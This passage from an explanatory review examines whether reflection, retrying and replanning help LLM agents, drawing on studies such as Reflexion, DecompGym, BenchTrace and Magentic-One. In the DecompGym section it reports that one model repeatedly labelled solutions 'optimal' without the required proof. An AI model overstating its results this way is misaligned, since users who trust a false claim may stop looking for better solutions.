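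The two agents had similar totals but solved partly different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the memory-free agent missed, and missed 13 that the memory-free agent solved. On HotpotQA, the numbers were two and three. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between using lessons from failures and continuing to explore. They may be right, but two runs of plain retrying would also solve different tasks by chance. A second memory-free run would show how much of the difference is due to the lessons.

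The action records give clearer evidence of what a reflection does. In the mixed versions on ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 37.6% of trials when its reflections were hidden and 10.9% when it could see them. On HotpotQA, the figures were 20.0% and 4.9%. Across all five versions, none of the 461 exact repeats succeeded. Changed sequences succeeded 19.5% of the time on ALFWorld and 6.0% on HotpotQA.

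So a visible reflection made the agent change what it did, and a log of these runs would show more replanning, but most of the new plans also failed. After six trials, the memory-free agent had done almost as well on ALFWorld, even though many of its attempts exactly repeated earlier ones.

### The same number of tokens spent on fresh answers

If a reflecting agent generates several times as much text as a single attempt, it could instead use the extra tokens to generate more answers to the same question. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared these two approaches on mathematics problems. The baseline, majority voting, samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared its accuracy with that of majority voting using the same number of tokens.

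The study tested seven methods on two sets of 150 problems, using versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. No method received external feedback. Of the 36 comparisons, none showed a method reliably ahead of majority voting and ten showed one reliably behind. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output, and two remained significant after a stricter correction for the total number of comparisons. In all 18 comparisons involving self-inspection, the method scored below majority voting.

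In the ordinary version of Reflexion here, the scaffold asked the model after each answer whether the answer was correct, and the model reflected and retried only if it said no. The 1.5B model approved all 300 of its answers, so it never reflected. On GSM8K's school math problems, this version still scored 3.9 points above the equal-cost baseline, but the lead wasn't statistically significant and reflection can't have caused it.

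The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K problems and 31% of the harder MATH-500 problems. The same scaffold therefore makes close to a single call with one model and revises repeatedly with another. An accuracy score alone doesn't show which of these an experimenter has tested.

This version relies on the model's own opinion of whether it failed, whereas Shinn and colleagues mostly used outside verdicts. That change turns the method into intrinsic self-correction, so Mirzaei's description of it as Reflexion as originally specified is not quite accurate. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Reflexion works when something reliable detects the failure.

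To test reflection itself, Mirzaei added a forced version that always reflected and retried three times. The table compares its accuracy with that of a single answer and of majority voting for the same number of generated tokens.

| Model and test | One answer | Three forced reflections | Majority vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
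| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

Forced reflection never beat the single answer, even though it generated four to seven times as many tokens. Self-Refine scored exactly the same as the single answer in five of the six settings, which fits the tiny gains it made on mathematics in 2023.

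Another comparison isolates the difficulty of judging answers. Mirzaei tested two ways of choosing among the same eight answers to each problem: asking the model to pick the best one and taking the most common one. For the 1.5B model, taking the most common answer was better by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. For the 7B model, the advantage shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, neither significant. Larger models might judge well enough to beat this method, but the experiment didn't test them.

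Majority voting is a strong alternative to reflection only when the scaffold can compare the answers and discard the extra attempts. Numerical answers are easy to compare, but eight rewritten essays have no majority, and an agent can't take back extra emails once it has sent them. The study shows that reflection was a poor use of tokens on these problems, where voting was available, but it doesn't test an agent that learns from the environment between attempts.

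### Lessons written with the answer in view

An earlier experiment reached a much more favourable conclusion about reflection because its models had far more information to reflect on. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, now long superseded, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After a wrong answer, the scaffold showed the model the correct answer and asked it to explain its mistake, solve the problem again and write advice for the future. A program then blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the reflection, and the model tried the question again with one or more kinds of reflection in its prompt.

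GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong at first. The table gives its score after the second attempt.

| What GPT-4 saw before answering again | Score (%) | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 78.6 | none |
| Only the news that it had been wrong | 82.7 | 41 |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2 | 46 |
| General advice | 84.0 | 54 |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9 | 63 |
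| An explanation of the error | 87.6 | 90 |
| A worked solution | 92.5 | 139 |
| All six kinds of reflection | 93.2 | 146 |
| All six, with the answer left in | 97.1 | 185 |

Renze and Guven conclude that every kind of reflection improves performance, but they acknowledge that the more detailed kinds indirectly guide the model towards the right answer. A worked solution with the final letter blanked out is still very close to an answer. The keywords and the general advice reveal the least, and they fixed only 5 and 13 more errors, respectively, than telling the model only that it had made a mistake.

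Even that is more information than a memory-free retry receives. But as on CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 fixed fewer errors than random elimination would be expected to fix.

The reported statistical significance means little because the scaffold retried only the wrong answers. Renze and Guven's test compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. The second number is always zero in their design, so almost any second attempt would pass the test.

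Gemini 1.5 Pro is an exception, because reflection with the answer redacted helped it about as much as being told it was wrong. It scored 81.3% when told only that it had made a mistake and 81.5% with all six kinds of redacted reflection. When the answer was left in, it scored 97.2%.

### When a judge names the fault

A coding agent can sometimes get a specific account of its mistake without an answer key. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting as few pieces of stock material as possible to supply the widths ordered. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits the problem into a master problem and smaller subproblems, which exchange information as they are solved.

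A program passed if it ran within 60 seconds, returned a valid solution within 1% of the optimum, and was judged to have followed the method. The judge was a separate call to GPT-6 Astra that read the code and wrote down its reasons. After a failure, the agent had up to nine more attempts. Under regeneration, it started each one from the original task. Under reflection, another call to the same model read the failed program, its output and the judge's reasons, then wrote advice. The next attempt received the old program and the advice.

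The study tested 12 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for a total of 972 pairs of model and problem. The first attempt passed in 853 of them. Regeneration and reflection both started from the same 119 failures.

| Attempts allowed | Failures fixed by regeneration | Failures fixed by reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 94 |
| 3 | 83 | 110 |
| 10 | 110 | 117 |

Reflection fixed as many failures in three attempts as regeneration did in ten. As on ALFWorld, the advantage was large at first and nearly disappeared with more attempts.

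Much of reflection's early advantage comes from one model and one rule. Each program had to label its solution "optimal" or "feasible", and it could use "optimal" only if the algorithm had proved that no better solution existed. The judge rejected 96 attempts for claiming optimality without proof, 92 of them by Claude Sonnet 5. When Cheng and colleagues counted these attempts as passes if the solution was otherwise good enough, reflection's lead fell from 27 pairs to eight after two attempts, from 27 to ten after three, and from seven to five after ten.

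The rule matters because someone who trusts a false "optimal" may stop looking for a better solution. But most of the 27-pair lead reflects how well the judge's text got one model to obey a single requirement, and only a small part reflects general debugging ability.

In one problem, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 found a way to fill an order with 87 pieces of stock, the true minimum, but labelled it optimal without the necessary check. The judge explained what was missing. After reflection, the model's next program returned the same 87 pieces, included the check, and passed. Under regeneration, the model made the same unproved claim in all ten attempts.

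The task prompt included the rule from the beginning, but the model kept failing to apply it until the judge pointed to the relevant place in its code. The feedback therefore did not introduce a new requirement, unlike the late instructions that inflated Self-Refine's results.

Reflection worked far less well when the feedback didn't locate the fault. After the judge rejected an attempt, the next reflection attempt passed every check in 41 of 44 cases. When a solution was valid but too far from the optimum, the only feedback was that the objective had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this second kind. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of the 81 problems with reflection and 76 without.

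These figures can't show how much the reflection call itself contributed. The judge had already supplied the verdict and the diagnosis, and the reflecting agent also got its old program back, so it could repair a line instead of starting again. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a scaffold that passes on the old program and the judge's reasons without asking the model to reflect, and they note that their design doesn't separate the effects of the old program, the judge's reasons and the advice. They also ran each policy only once per model and problem.

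### Mistakes that retrying cannot fix

Trying again helps when the last attempt failed through bad luck, but it does little about a mistake the model makes every time, such as the one Claude Sonnet 5 made in all ten attempts at the cutting problem. A written lesson is most likely to help with these repeated mistakes, provided that something in the failure reveals them. GPT-5.4 nano's hasty shopping may be a milder example of such a mistake. The shop's rejections gave no reason, but they contradicted the model's belief that it had bought the right product.

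Retrying helps least on tasks that a model almost never solves unaided. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented with simulated physics puzzles, and a second model call turned the records into notes on strategies and common mistakes. On the two hardest kinds of puzzle, models without this preparation had success rates near zero. With the notes, GPT-6 Astra's success rates rose to 100% and 76%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 83% and 96%. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 50 attempts would solve a puzzle only about 40% of the time. The notes recorded what the agents had learned about the puzzles' physics from their experiments, so they contained much more than a model's opinion of its own failure.

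A smaller gain in the same paper is harder to credit to the notes. Strategies learned on easier puzzles raised success on a catapult puzzle from 11% to 44%. With an 11% chance each, at least one of five independent attempts would also succeed about 44% of the time, if the agent could tell when it had succeeded. With the notes, the agent reached that rate in a single attempt, but an operator who can run five attempts might get a similar result without storing anything.

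When an agent's attempts use few resources and can be undone, the evidence favours retrying first and adding reflection only if it beats that baseline. Reflection is worth adding sooner when attempts use many resources, when the agent keeps making the same mistake, or when a test or judge can identify what went wrong. In most of these experiments, when a model knew only that it had failed, having it explain why added little beyond what another attempt would have found.

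## When the stored lesson is wrong

Unlike an agent that retries without memory, an agent that stores lessons can carry a mistake from one trial to the next. Suppose the model attributes its first failure to the wrong cause, and the second trial fails too. The model writes its next reflection with the first one in its prompt, and may well repeat it in slightly different words. The prompt then contains two lessons that agree, though the second is based on no new evidence. Reflexion's loop has no step that checks a lesson against the record of the attempt before storing it.

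A false lesson can also keep the agent from discovering the mistake. If the agent has recorded that a drawer is locked, it will stop trying the drawer and so never see it open.

Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for mistaking a product of one's own mind for something one observed. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, which is usually an error in a single piece of generated text. A confabulating agent stores the false text, acts on it and reinforces it in later reflections.

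### Measuring repetition

To look for such cases, Dixit and colleagues reanalysed public Reflexion logs of an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. It had up to 15 trials at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. For a task with stored reflections M = {r₀, …, rₙ}, they define the Reflection Repetition Rate as

RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1)

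where sim scores how closely two strings of text match. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and two of the last four are near copies, RRR is 2/4 = 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen.

Fifty of the 134 tasks needed at least one reflection, and 16 of those 50 (32%) had frozen memory. Those 16 took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. RRR rose with the number of trials (rank correlation 0.81).

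Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself. An agent that fails once writes only one reflection, so it has no earlier one to repeat. The paper's trial counts match the number of failures, so an average of 1.5 means that at least about half of the unfrozen tasks had only one reflection. The measure also doesn't distinguish false lessons from sound ones. An agent that writes the same sound advice five times without following it gets an RRR of 1, and one that keeps rewording the same false diagnosis can score 0.

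### Zero mentions in 121 reflections

Each ALFWorld task has a target object, such as the mug in "put a cool mug in coffee machine". Dixit and colleagues count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't mention this object. By that test, all 121 reflections in the 16 frozen tasks were confabulated. In the mug task, all 14 reflections referred to a tomato and a microwave, although the game displayed the real task again at the start of every trial.

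A result as extreme as 0 of 121 could also come from a clerical error. The researchers took each target object from the name of the folder that holds the game file. If the old logs numbered the tasks in a different order from the files, the reflections about a tomato might be accurate accounts of a tomato task. The paper doesn't report a check for this, though it would be easy to do because the record of an attempt includes a line that begins "Your task is to".

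There is some reason to suspect a mismatch, because the zero appears only in the old logs. When Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks themselves, with a changed prompt or with GPT-4o mini, at least 86% of the reflections named the target. They did not rerun the ordinary Reflexion prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo, which would have shown whether the zero came from the agent or from the old logs. However, the reflections for at least three tasks named the right destination but the wrong object. A simple mix-up would not usually produce that pattern, though household tasks can share a destination by chance. Until someone compares the logs with their own task lines, the figure is weak evidence that agents forget what they are doing.

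The paper also compares ALFWorld with other tests and argues that memory freezes when feedback is only pass or fail, while specific error messages keep it changing. It reports frozen memory in 82% of WebShop tasks, 46% of HotpotQA questions and 17% of programming problems. The HotpotQA figure can't follow the definition above, because the table gives an average RRR of 0.059 for HotpotQA, and if 46 of 100 questions had an RRR of at least 0.5, the average would be at least 0.23. According to the text, the 46 are questions that the agent never answered correctly, and 0.059 is how often it corrected a wrong answer. The text then compares this correction rate with "64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop", which are repetition rates, so an agent that copied its old lessons more often would seem to correct itself more often.

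Without HotpotQA, the evidence for specific feedback is weak. The difference between 16 of 50 ALFWorld tasks and 4 of 23 programming problems could easily be due to chance. The WebShop result, 55 of 67, is much clearer. More than half of the frozen WebShop reflections described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying the size, colour or price limit that the agent had missed. Shinn and colleagues had also found the reflections unhelpful on WebShop.

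### Removing the lessons or repairing them

Frozen memory might cause the failures, or hard tasks might cause both the failures and the repetition. To test which, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with a limit of ten trials, wiping the memory before each trial. They also tried two new reflection prompts and another model.

| Version | Tasks solved | Reflections naming the target | Average RRR |
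|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no memory | 2 of 16 | none written | none |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fixed three-part form | 2 of 16 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, failures extracted by a program | 3 of 16 | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 of 16 | 142 of 142 (100%) | 0.53 |

Without memory, the agent solved two tasks in one trial each, whereas the logged runs with memory had lasted seven and eight trials. Dixit and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the stored lessons did harm. They may be right, but the evidence is only one run of each task without memory. The original agent also had no lessons in its first trial of each task, yet it failed both.

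The researchers attribute the agent's failure on the other 14 tasks to a lack of ability, but their own table complicates this explanation. They write that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials, while the table's trial counts show it solving 12. If memory was to blame on the two easier tasks, then by the same reasoning it must have helped on the ten that the original agent solved and the memory-free agent did not. More likely, the rerun differed from the original experiment in some other way.

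The most promising fix moved part of the diagnosis from the model to a program, which searched the record of the failed attempt for loops of identical actions and for actions that had returned "Nothing happens". The scaffold listed these in the reflection prompt and told the model to explain them without inventing its own interpretation. Repetition fell sharply, and 86% of the reflections named the target. But the new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact object names, which may account for much of the increase in reflections that named the target.

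Better reflections hardly improved the results. The agent now solved three tasks, including the two it could solve without memory. The third was a mug-and-desk-lamp task like the one in the Reflexion paper, where the extracted message led the agent to look for a different lamp. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time but solved no more tasks than an agent with no lessons. For nine trials in a row on one task, it turned the numbered advice in its reflections into game commands, all of which failed.

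In programming, where the extracted signal was the failing test and the type of error, the agent solved two of the four frozen problems before the repair and two after it, gaining one and losing another. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt and wrote no reflections for them. In the other two, the model repeated itself more after the scaffold identified the exact test that had failed, with RRR rising from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

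### Detecting, locating and diagnosing a failure

Naming the right object is a low bar for a diagnosis. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, set a higher one. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested self-correction with an answer key.) They collected 1,821 records of agents' attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores, simulated science and shopping. Two language models marked where each attempt had gone wrong and why, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main failures. The researchers then put three questions to Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1:

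- **Detection:** does the agent's performance have room for improvement?
- **Localisation:** in which steps did it go wrong? An answer passes if its range of steps A overlaps enough with the marked range B, so that |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.6.
- **Diagnosis:** what went wrong in the marked steps? Another model judges whether the answer describes the same failure as the annotation.

Both models answered the detection question correctly for about 94% of the records. Detection takes little insight, at least with the published prompt for the text adventures, which gives the agent's score and the maximum score. When a model had to pass all three stages in order, it succeeded on fewer than 30% of the records.

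A second experiment tested whether understanding a failure helps an agent avoid it. The agent received the record of a failed attempt, followed by up to nine records without that kind of mistake. It then took over another recorded attempt just before the point where the same kind of mistake had occurred. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which the agent avoided the mistake. The table covers mistakes made at a single step, such as ignoring a warning.

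| What the model got right about the earlier failure | Cases | Avoidance rate (%) | Rate in all other cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,302 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| Detection and location | 745 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Detection, location and diagnosis | 363 | 48.5 | 37.3 |

A fully correct reflection went with a higher avoidance rate, though the agent still repeated the mistake in more than half of those cases. Correct location went with a slightly lower one. The real contrast is larger than the table suggests, because the 745 cases include the 363 with a correct diagnosis. Subtracting those leaves 382 cases in which the model found the right step and gave the wrong cause:

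(745 × 0.346 − 363 × 0.485) / 382 ≈ 0.21

In these cases the agent avoided the mistake about 21% of the time, roughly half as often as when the model had not located the failure.

Huang and colleagues suggest that knowing where it failed, but not why, gives an agent nothing to act on and may mislead it. In the office example, an agent might correctly record that the install command failed but blame a misspelt package name. On its next attempt, it would change the spelling when it reached the same command, while an agent without that note might reread the error message and notice the blocked server.

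That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The table pools six kinds of task, and agents avoid mistakes much more often in some than in others. A ReAct agent with no memory of earlier attempts avoided 15% of mistakes in ALFWorld and 58% in the shopping task. If the misdiagnosed cases came mostly from tasks with low avoidance rates, the lesson might not explain the result. The researchers also seem to have graded the model's answers to the three questions, not the lesson that the agent stored.

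With Qwen3-32B, a Reflexion agent avoided past mistakes about as often as a ReAct agent. Their rates were within three points of each other on four of the six kinds of task. Reflexion was about seven points ahead on science tasks and four behind on shopping tasks.

A lesson that was accurate in one task can also mislead an agent in another. After failing a detective game, one agent recorded that the restaurant to the north was "a trap leading to death". When agents failed one text adventure and went straight to a different one, all six methods that kept memories scored slightly below the agent that kept none.

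### Thirteen readings of one recipe

Resetting the task doesn't remove a false lesson if the scaffold keeps its notes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that saves checkpoints as the agent works. When a reviewer (another call to the same model) judges that the attempt is stuck, the scaffold returns the environment and the conversation to an earlier checkpoint but deliberately keeps notes on what the agent has learned.

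These notes help on average. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, showing them to the acting agent raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 69.4% to 76.8%. Yu and colleagues also describe two failed runs that show how notes can go wrong. They chose these runs because the agent kept returning to checkpoints, and they let them run longer than usual, so the runs can't tell us how often notes fail.

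In one example, the agent had to make red paper in ScienceWorld. Within four steps it had found a recipe for mixing paper and red paint. When it tried to pick up the paper, the game returned a message that no known action matched the input. In its first note on picking up items, the reviewer wrote that the item had to be "present and accessible". In a later version it added that the item might have to be in a specific state or location, and in another that the agent needed the item's correct name.

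Every version assumes that the agent is failing to refer to the paper properly, though each looks like progress. The agent tried 39 times to refer to the paper, varying the verb and the name. It also read the recipe 13 times, fetched the red paint from another room and went back to an earlier checkpoint 14 times, but it never entered the command "mix". By the end, two-thirds of the knowledge recorded in its notes repeated something already there.

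None of the notes led the agent to try "mix", the obvious untested idea. Yu and colleagues don't show that it would have worked, and the agent might first have had to put the paper in the cup of paint.

In the other failed run, a false lesson persisted after the state that produced it was gone. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in ALFWorld. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens". The reviewer attributed the failures to the objects and recorded in several notes that the cloth was "not interactable". On the fourth rollback, the scaffold finally returned the agent to the start with an empty hand. The agent should then have been able to pick up the cloth, but the notes still listed it as not interactable. The agent picked up the towel again and got stuck in the same way.

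The notes may not be the only reason the agent went for the towel, because it had also done so in its first attempt, before it had any notes. But they gave it no reason to choose differently, and they contained advice against the one object it needed.

The reviewer's prompt included warnings against both errors. According to the prompt, an action that keeps having no effect most likely fails because of the agent's own position or state, and the reviewer should not restate existing notes. The scaffold also filtered out duplicate notes, but it compared them literally, so it missed a pair that listed the same two objects in opposite orders.

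### New wording and new plans

Someone reading only the notes on the red paper would think the model was refining its theory after each failure. Counting changes in behaviour would also miss the problem, because each new name for the paper makes a different command, and a program that looks for exact repeats would treat many of the 39 attempts as new. To tell whether an approach is new, a reader has to check whether the assumption behind each action about the cause of the failure has changed.

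A model can also describe a failure correctly and then repeat it. Late in the cloth run, the agent asked for a rollback because cleaning the towel in the sink had failed "as established in earlier attempts". The scaffold sent it back two steps, and the agent tried the sink again.

Success doesn't prove understanding either, as the mug example in the Reflexion paper suggested. Yu and colleagues describe a successful ScienceWorld run in which the command "pick up battery" failed because the battery was in the workshop and the agent was in the bedroom. The agent blamed the syntax, and the scaffold saved a note saying so. A rollback then returned the agent to the workshop, for a reason unrelated to the battery's location, and the same command worked. The note about syntax stayed in memory.

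## Separate planners and what makes them issue a new plan

In a ReAct agent, the plan is text that the model writes between actions. Many developers instead divide the work between a planner, which writes the plan, and an executor, which chooses the actions. Each is usually a language model with its own prompt, and a scaffold passes text between them. The scaffold also needs a rule for when to call the planner again, and much of what looks like replanning in the log results from that rule.

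### What passes between planner and executor

In the simplest version, the scaffold calls the planner only once. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The planner receives the user's request and a screenshot of the opening page, and writes a plan. At each step, the executor receives that plan and the current state of the browser, and chooses one action, such as a click, up to a limit of 30. The planner gets no feedback, so if a page lacks a button that the plan mentions, the executor has to continue with the same plan in its prompt.

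Most systems write the plan as a numbered list of subgoals, but Zambrano and colleagues also tried a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) and a short narrative. The formats differ in how much freedom they leave the executor.

The planner and executor can be different models. Zambrano and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three models, including one in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote plans for Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out. If a mixed pair like this also replanned, saying that "the model" had changed its plan would be ambiguous, because one model would have met the obstacle and the other would have written the new plan.

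Zambrano and colleagues call a plan static if nobody revisits it, and dynamic otherwise. They divide dynamic planning into reactive planning, which happens when the executor runs into a problem, and proactive planning, which happens at every step. The reactive category includes quite different arrangements, because the signal of a problem may come from a counter in the scaffold, an error from a tool or the model's own judgement.

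### A new plan after every action

*PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that replans on a fixed schedule. In one example, the request is "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project". The planner receives the request and the opening page and writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor receives the plan and the page's HTML (the code that defines the page) and clicks the "Contributors" link. The scaffold then gives the new page and the earlier plans and actions to the planner, which writes a complete new plan for the rest of the task.

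In this example, the second plan can name the top contributor because the planner has now seen the list, so the plan changes even though nothing has gone wrong. Erdogan and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the plan carries forward what the agent has learned and the system needs no separate memory.

According to the paper, the planner writes a new plan after every action. The paper lists this as a limitation because it slows the agent down, and suggests that the executor could decide when to replan. The successful runs collected for training averaged eight steps, so the planner would write seven or eight more plans after the first in a task of that length.

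However, the examples in the appendix don't show this many plans. In one, an agent has to report the number of successful orders for each month of 2022. The agent takes six actions before the log shows what the paper labels the "First Replan". The appendix may leave out the plans in between, or the examples may resemble the training data, for which a teacher model received an original plan and the record of a run up to a point that required replanning.

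In another example, readers could easily mistake a scheduled plan for a response to failure. The user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The first plan has seven steps and begins with a search for libraries at CMU. The executor searches for "Library at CMU" on the map website and gets "No results found". The next plan has four steps and begins with a search for libraries near CMU.

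The appendix presents this as what the replanner does "when an execution failure occurs", but according to the rest of the paper, the planner would have written a new plan at that point even if the search had succeeded. The scaffold triggered the replanning. The model then diagnosed the failure, citing the message about missing results in its reasoning and concluding that the query had to change.

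The model also attributes the failed search to "the user", although the executor made it. This mistake might help, because Tsui found that models correct an error more readily when it appears in someone else's text, and a separate planner reads the executor's actions as someone else's. Nobody has tested whether this effect holds for planners.

The new plan also loses part of the task. The original plan ended by working out the walking time, which the user wanted, but the new one ends by identifying the closest library and reporting the result. A later plan might restore the question about time, but each scheduled call gives the planner another chance to drop something the previous plan had right.

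Zambrano and colleagues compared their static planner with agents that have no separate planner and replan at every step. A single model writes a new list of subgoals and chooses the next action in the same reply. In the logs, these agents often fell into loops of repeated actions, even though they kept writing new plans.

A scheduled planner writes new plans whether or not something has failed, so a new plan is no evidence that the agent noticed a failure. Changes in the plan's content are better evidence, but they need to be compared with the changes that follow successful actions. Zambrano and colleagues set their planner to vary its output, so it could write different plans from the same request and screenshot. If plans change as much after a successful click as after a failed search, the failure explains little of the change.

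### A counter for lack of progress

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system that replans only when work has stalled. A lead agent called the Orchestrator directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps two records, called ledgers.

The Orchestrator starts with a task ledger, where it writes down the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and its educated guesses. It then reads a description of each team member and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns steps to particular agents. Fourney and colleagues describe this plan as a hint that neither the Orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow exactly.

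The progress ledger guides the work from step to step. In each round, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the answers indicate repetition or a lack of progress, the scaffold adds one to a stall counter. In the paper's experiments, when the counter went above two, the scaffold stopped the round and had the Orchestrator reflect on what might have gone wrong, what it had learned and what it might do differently. The Orchestrator then updated the facts and guesses in the task ledger and revised the plan.

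After each revision, the scaffold clears the other agents' contexts. They start again without their record of the failed attempts, so they depend on the Orchestrator's ledger and instructions. If the Orchestrator recorded the wrong cause of failure in the ledger, the other agents have little evidence to correct it.

The model and the scaffold share the decision to replan. In Reflexion's household tasks, a hand-written rule could count repeated actions without calling a model. Here a model judges whether the team is stuck, but a programmer sets how many such judgements force a new plan. Microsoft's Agent Framework offers developers a version of this design, and its documentation sets the stall limit to three in one sample program and to one in another. Given the same judgements from the same model, the second program could replan much sooner.

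According to Fourney and colleagues, the counter gives the team a limited number of chances to recover from small errors. Before these run out, the Orchestrator can try something else by giving an agent a different instruction, without changing the plan in the task ledger. Measuring adaptability by counting revised plans would therefore rank a team that struggles for three rounds, and then produces a reflection and a revised plan, above one that fixes a problem at once without formal replanning.

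Other versions of the design give the model or the user more control over replanning. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the model records in the progress ledger whether the plan needs replacing. A single "yes" sends the Orchestrator back to planning, and the user has to approve the new plan. The model has more control over the timing than in Magentic-One, although the scaffold still repeatedly prompts it to decide. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, developers can also let a person review each plan and send it back with comments, which makes the manager agent replan. A thoughtful change of direction in a log might therefore have begun with a user's comment.

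### A failed call and a search algorithm

The planner can be a search algorithm instead of a language model, as in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). There, a language model translates the user's request into goals, one for each result the user wants, and a program turns the list of available tools into a formal model of what each tool needs and provides.

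For a tool c, this model contains an action a_c with three sets of facts:

pre(a_c) = Av(In(c)) ∪ K_pre

add(a_c) = Av(Out(c)) ∪ K_add

del(a_c) = K_del

The conditions in pre(a_c) must be true before the agent can use the tool. Afterwards, those in add(a_c) become true and those in del(a_c) stop being true. In(c) and Out(c) are the tool's required inputs and possible outputs, and Av means that the agent has a value for each of them. The K sets contain extra rules that people supply, such as that sending a text message requires cellular service.

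If s is the set of facts that hold now, the set after action a is

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where s \ del(a) means s without the deleted facts. A plan is valid if every action's requirements hold when its turn comes and all the goals hold at the end. The algorithm explores shorter sequences before longer ones, so the first valid plan it finds is also a shortest one.

These plans are abstract because the values are unknown until the tools return them. Suppose a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday and in Nice on Tuesday. The search returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The agent needs seven calls, because Nice and Tuesday each require their own lookup.

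A second language-model role, the execution model, fills this gap. At each step it can carry out the next planned action, insert up to four supporting calls, or stop and report to the user. The scaffold accepts inserted calls only if the rest of the plan remains valid. The execution model can therefore extend a plan, but it can't remove or reorder the results the user requested.

The scaffold runs the search again when a call fails, when a response lacks a required output, when the remaining plan becomes invalid, or when a check rejects a result. The first three triggers depend on a tool's response or a fixed rule, while the check on results relies partly on another language model. This verifier compares each result with the request and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown", and only "supported" counts as success.

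The verifier can trigger a new plan by mistakenly rejecting a step that succeeded. If it rejected a text message that the agent had sent correctly, the search would put the message back into the plan. The scaffold can block some repeated calls, but Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can make mistakes and that checking an action afterward can't undo it if it was wrong.

A new search doesn't always produce a different plan. Under the system's rules, a failed call adds no facts and often deletes none. The algorithm then starts from the same facts and goals as before and should find the same plan. Any change in the agent's next attempt then comes from the execution model, which may choose other inputs or add a supporting call.

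The search can also establish that no plan exists, in which case the agent reports that it could not finish the task. In the office example, a planner of this kind could end the run if there were no approved mirror. However, it would consider only the tools and rules in its model, so it could miss a plan that used an unlisted tool. The search also stops after examining 2,048 states, which does not show that no plan exists. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often runs ended in each way.

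An error from a tool need not lead to a new plan. In *M-PLAN* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent works from a list of milestones. When it takes an invalid action or gets stuck, the scaffold calls another model to write a hint. That model describes the current situation and the milestone the agent should be working on, then suggests how to reach it and what to do next. The milestones stay the same. Someone reading the log could easily mistake the hint for a new plan, because it comes straight after a failure and is meant to change what the agent does next.

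### When the model can choose

A scaffold can also let the model decide when to replan by giving it a tool for writing and changing the plan. Coding agents often have such a tool. The model sends it a list of steps, marks them as complete while it works, and can submit a different list at any time. The tool typically only stores the list, so the model has to diagnose any problems. Erdogan and colleagues suggest a similar change to their web agent, in which the executor would decide when to replan.

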